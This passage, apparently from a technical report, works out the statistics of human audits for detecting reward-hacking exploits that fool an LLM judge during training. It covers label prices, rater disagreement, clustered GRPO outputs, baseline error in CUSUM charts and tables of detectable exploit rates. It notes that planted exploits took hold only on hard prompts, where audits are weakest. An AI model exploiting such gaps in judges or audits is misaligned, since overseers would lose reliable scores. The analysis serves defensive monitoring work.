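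Li tried the reverse approach, sampling more often as evidence of a change accumulated. Each sample was a call to a strong judge, and the change was a decline in product quality. The rule cost 21% to 28% as much as having the judge score every item, compared with 43% for a fixed sampling rate of 30%, but it detected declines more slowly and less reliably than the fixed rate. On the faintest decline, it performed only as well as fixed-rate sampling on the same budget.

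### What audits cost

Human labels for validating a judge usually number in the hundreds. The recommendation audit described earlier covers about 300 outputs a week. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 responses to check a judge. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tests statistical estimates that combine model predictions with 300 to 500 human judgments. With 320 labels, the smallest detectable ramp ends at 0.39 noise units, even if the ramp's start and slope are known in advance.

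A larger audit, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), compared models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The research firm Sacra puts average expert pay at Mercor, a company that supplies such workers, above $85 an hour. At that rate, the comparisons for one model would cost more than $168,000 (own calculation).

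Simple labels are far cheaper. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgments of whether answers were correct, taking about six seconds for each. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $416 for 5,000 labels of hate speech in TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41 per example labelled by three crowdworkers.

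Discarded work can considerably raise the cost of labeling. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" was singular or plural, at a nominal cost of $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers excluded unreliable workers but still had to pay them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

Grading a policy's long answers is closer to the work in *RAVEL* (2026), where writing experts earned $10 for scoring nine model-written texts. Specialists can cost much more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, some of whose labelling tasks take several hours.

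The table shows what $10,000 would buy at these prices (own calculation), assuming that an oncologist needs one hour per label and that a test is given the ramp's start and slope.

| Type of label | Price per label | Labels for $10,000 | Smallest detectable final height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in a short comment | $0.083 | 120,000 | 0.02 |
| Meaning of "they", usable answers only | $0.93 | 10,700 | 0.07 |
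| Quality of a model-written text | $1.11 | 9,000 | 0.07 |
| Comparison of professional work | $85 | 118 | 0.65 |
| Oncologist's assessment | $500 | 20 | 1.6 |

The noise unit differs between these tasks, so equal heights do not mean equal harm, but the range is still wide enough to matter. At the lowest price, $10,000 would buy more than enough labels to cover every answer in a run of 76,800. At an oncologist's rate, the same budget would buy only enough labels to detect a change larger than the usual scatter of a single observation.

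A stronger model could replace some human raters, but it isn't always much cheaper. The sentiment study estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, similar to the price of three crowdworkers. A stronger model may also share the judge's flaws, so it is safer to use its scores to predict the gaps and correct the predictions with human labels. If the predictions explained half of the variance in the gap, each human label would be worth about two without predictions (own calculation, assuming plentiful predictions). An exploit that both models miss would make the predictions less useful, but the human labels would still correct them.

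### Rater error

With pass-fail scores, the gap differs from zero only when judge and rater disagree. If they disagree on a share d of outputs, equally often in each direction, the noise unit is √d. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, so d = 0.34 and the noise unit would be 0.58 instead of 0.4. With 500 labels, the smallest detectable ramp would end with the exploit in 18% of outputs instead of 13% (own calculation).

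A better judge would barely reduce this noise, because the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A judge as good as another expert would still leave a noise unit of 0.54. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a similar result using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one of the paper's distinctions, kappa was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans.

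Agreement also depends on what raters assess. The writing experts in *RAVEL* had a kappa of 0.71. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated emotional-support replies had a kappa of 0.80 on one criterion but only 0.40 on another. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed on 93% of the texts that language models labelled consistently and on 60% of the texts where the models differed. If judge and rater disagreed at those rates, the texts where the models differed would need 5.7 times as many labels as the others (own calculation). This is a problem for exploit detection because the exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted took hold only on hard prompts.

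Rater error can also hide part of the change. If two raters err independently and equally often in each direction, an agreement rate of 71% implies that each is wrong about 18% of the time. If an exploit then replaces good answers with bad ones that the judge still passes, the average audit score falls by only 65% of the true decline in quality, so the test needs 2.4 times as many labels. If the exploit instead makes the judge pass answers that were already bad, the judge's score rises and the full change appears in the gap between the judge and audit scores (own calculation).

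Is it better to have several people rate each output? For an average gap, usually not. Let V be the variance between outputs and U the variance of one rater's error. If K raters score each output and the budget is R ratings in total, the variance of the average gap is

(KV + U)/R

which is smallest when K = 1. If V and U are equal, three raters per output double the variance compared with one (own calculation).

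Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated comparisons between two models using rating patterns from five real datasets. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. But several of their measures compare the full distribution of opinions about each item, which a single rating cannot reveal and the average gap doesn't require. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which aims to predict the ratings of whole panels, made 15 budget comparisons and found that spreading labels over more items was better than concentrating them in every one, significantly so in 14.

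An audit that collects one rating per output should still use several raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the required budget increased when it accounted for raters' habits across items. A rater who is always strict only moves the baseline, but a change of rater halfway through a run can look like a jump in the gap. If ten raters share the work at random, replacing one with someone 0.3 noise units stricter raises the average gap by only 0.03 noise units.

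### Correlated outputs

GRPO generates several answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar gaps, so auditing them as a group tends to give less information than auditing the same number of answers to different prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that corrects for such clusters. The effective number of observations in a cluster falls from the number of scores, when they are uncorrelated, to one, when they are perfectly correlated.

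Between these extremes, clusters of m answers with a correlation of ρ multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 500 labels are equivalent to about 160 independent ones, and the smallest detectable height rises from 0.31 to 0.55. The nine comparisons per task in GDPval would have the same problem, and at a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would be equivalent to about 580 independent ones (own calculation).

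*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this correction and can simulate how many items a comparison needs. With small samples, the correction may not be enough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal approximations for fewer than a few hundred data points and finds that they can also fail when questions are clustered. The 100-label row in the budget table is therefore the least reliable. For a budget that small, betting tests that rely only on the range of the scores are safer.

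### An uncertain baseline

A baseline error affects every later observation in the same direction, so it doesn't average out during a run. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, demonstrated this with a CUSUM that would have a false-alarm interval of 100 if the baseline were known. When they estimated the baseline from past data, the actual interval varied substantially between datasets, even with 1,000 past observations.

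Setting the threshold so that the false-alarm interval averages 100 over all possible baselines makes short intervals more common. A few lucky baselines raise the average with very long intervals, so the adjusted threshold protects the unlucky ones less. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that early false alarms can become more likely even when the average interval grows. An error in the noise unit can be just as serious. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example in which estimating the variance put the false-alarm interval off by a factor of about 100.

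Gandy and Kvaløy resample the baseline data many times to see how much the required threshold varies. They then set the threshold high enough to guarantee the interval between false alarms for, say, 90% of possible baselines, which increases the detection delay only modestly.

Baseline error matters less when the required interval is short. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested a CUSUM for short production runs with a target interval of 30. With only 25 baseline groups, the actual interval was roughly 24 to 31. The paper still recommends at least 100 groups when the target must be met.

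The next table adds these complications one at a time to the 500-label budget (own calculation). Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column is the smallest detectable final share of outputs with the exploit, on the pass-fail scale.

| Assumption | Final height | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 16%, everything else known | 0.31 | 13% |
| Disagreement of 34%, as in GDPval | 0.31 | 18% |
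| Start and slope of the ramp unknown | 0.40 | 23% |
| Baseline estimated from the same 500 labels | 0.69 | 40% |
| Eight answers per prompt, with a correlation of 0.3 | 1.22 | 71% |

The auditor can avoid the increase from 40% to 71% by choosing one answer per prompt. Using another 500 labels on outputs from before training would then lower the smallest detectable share from 40% to about 29%.
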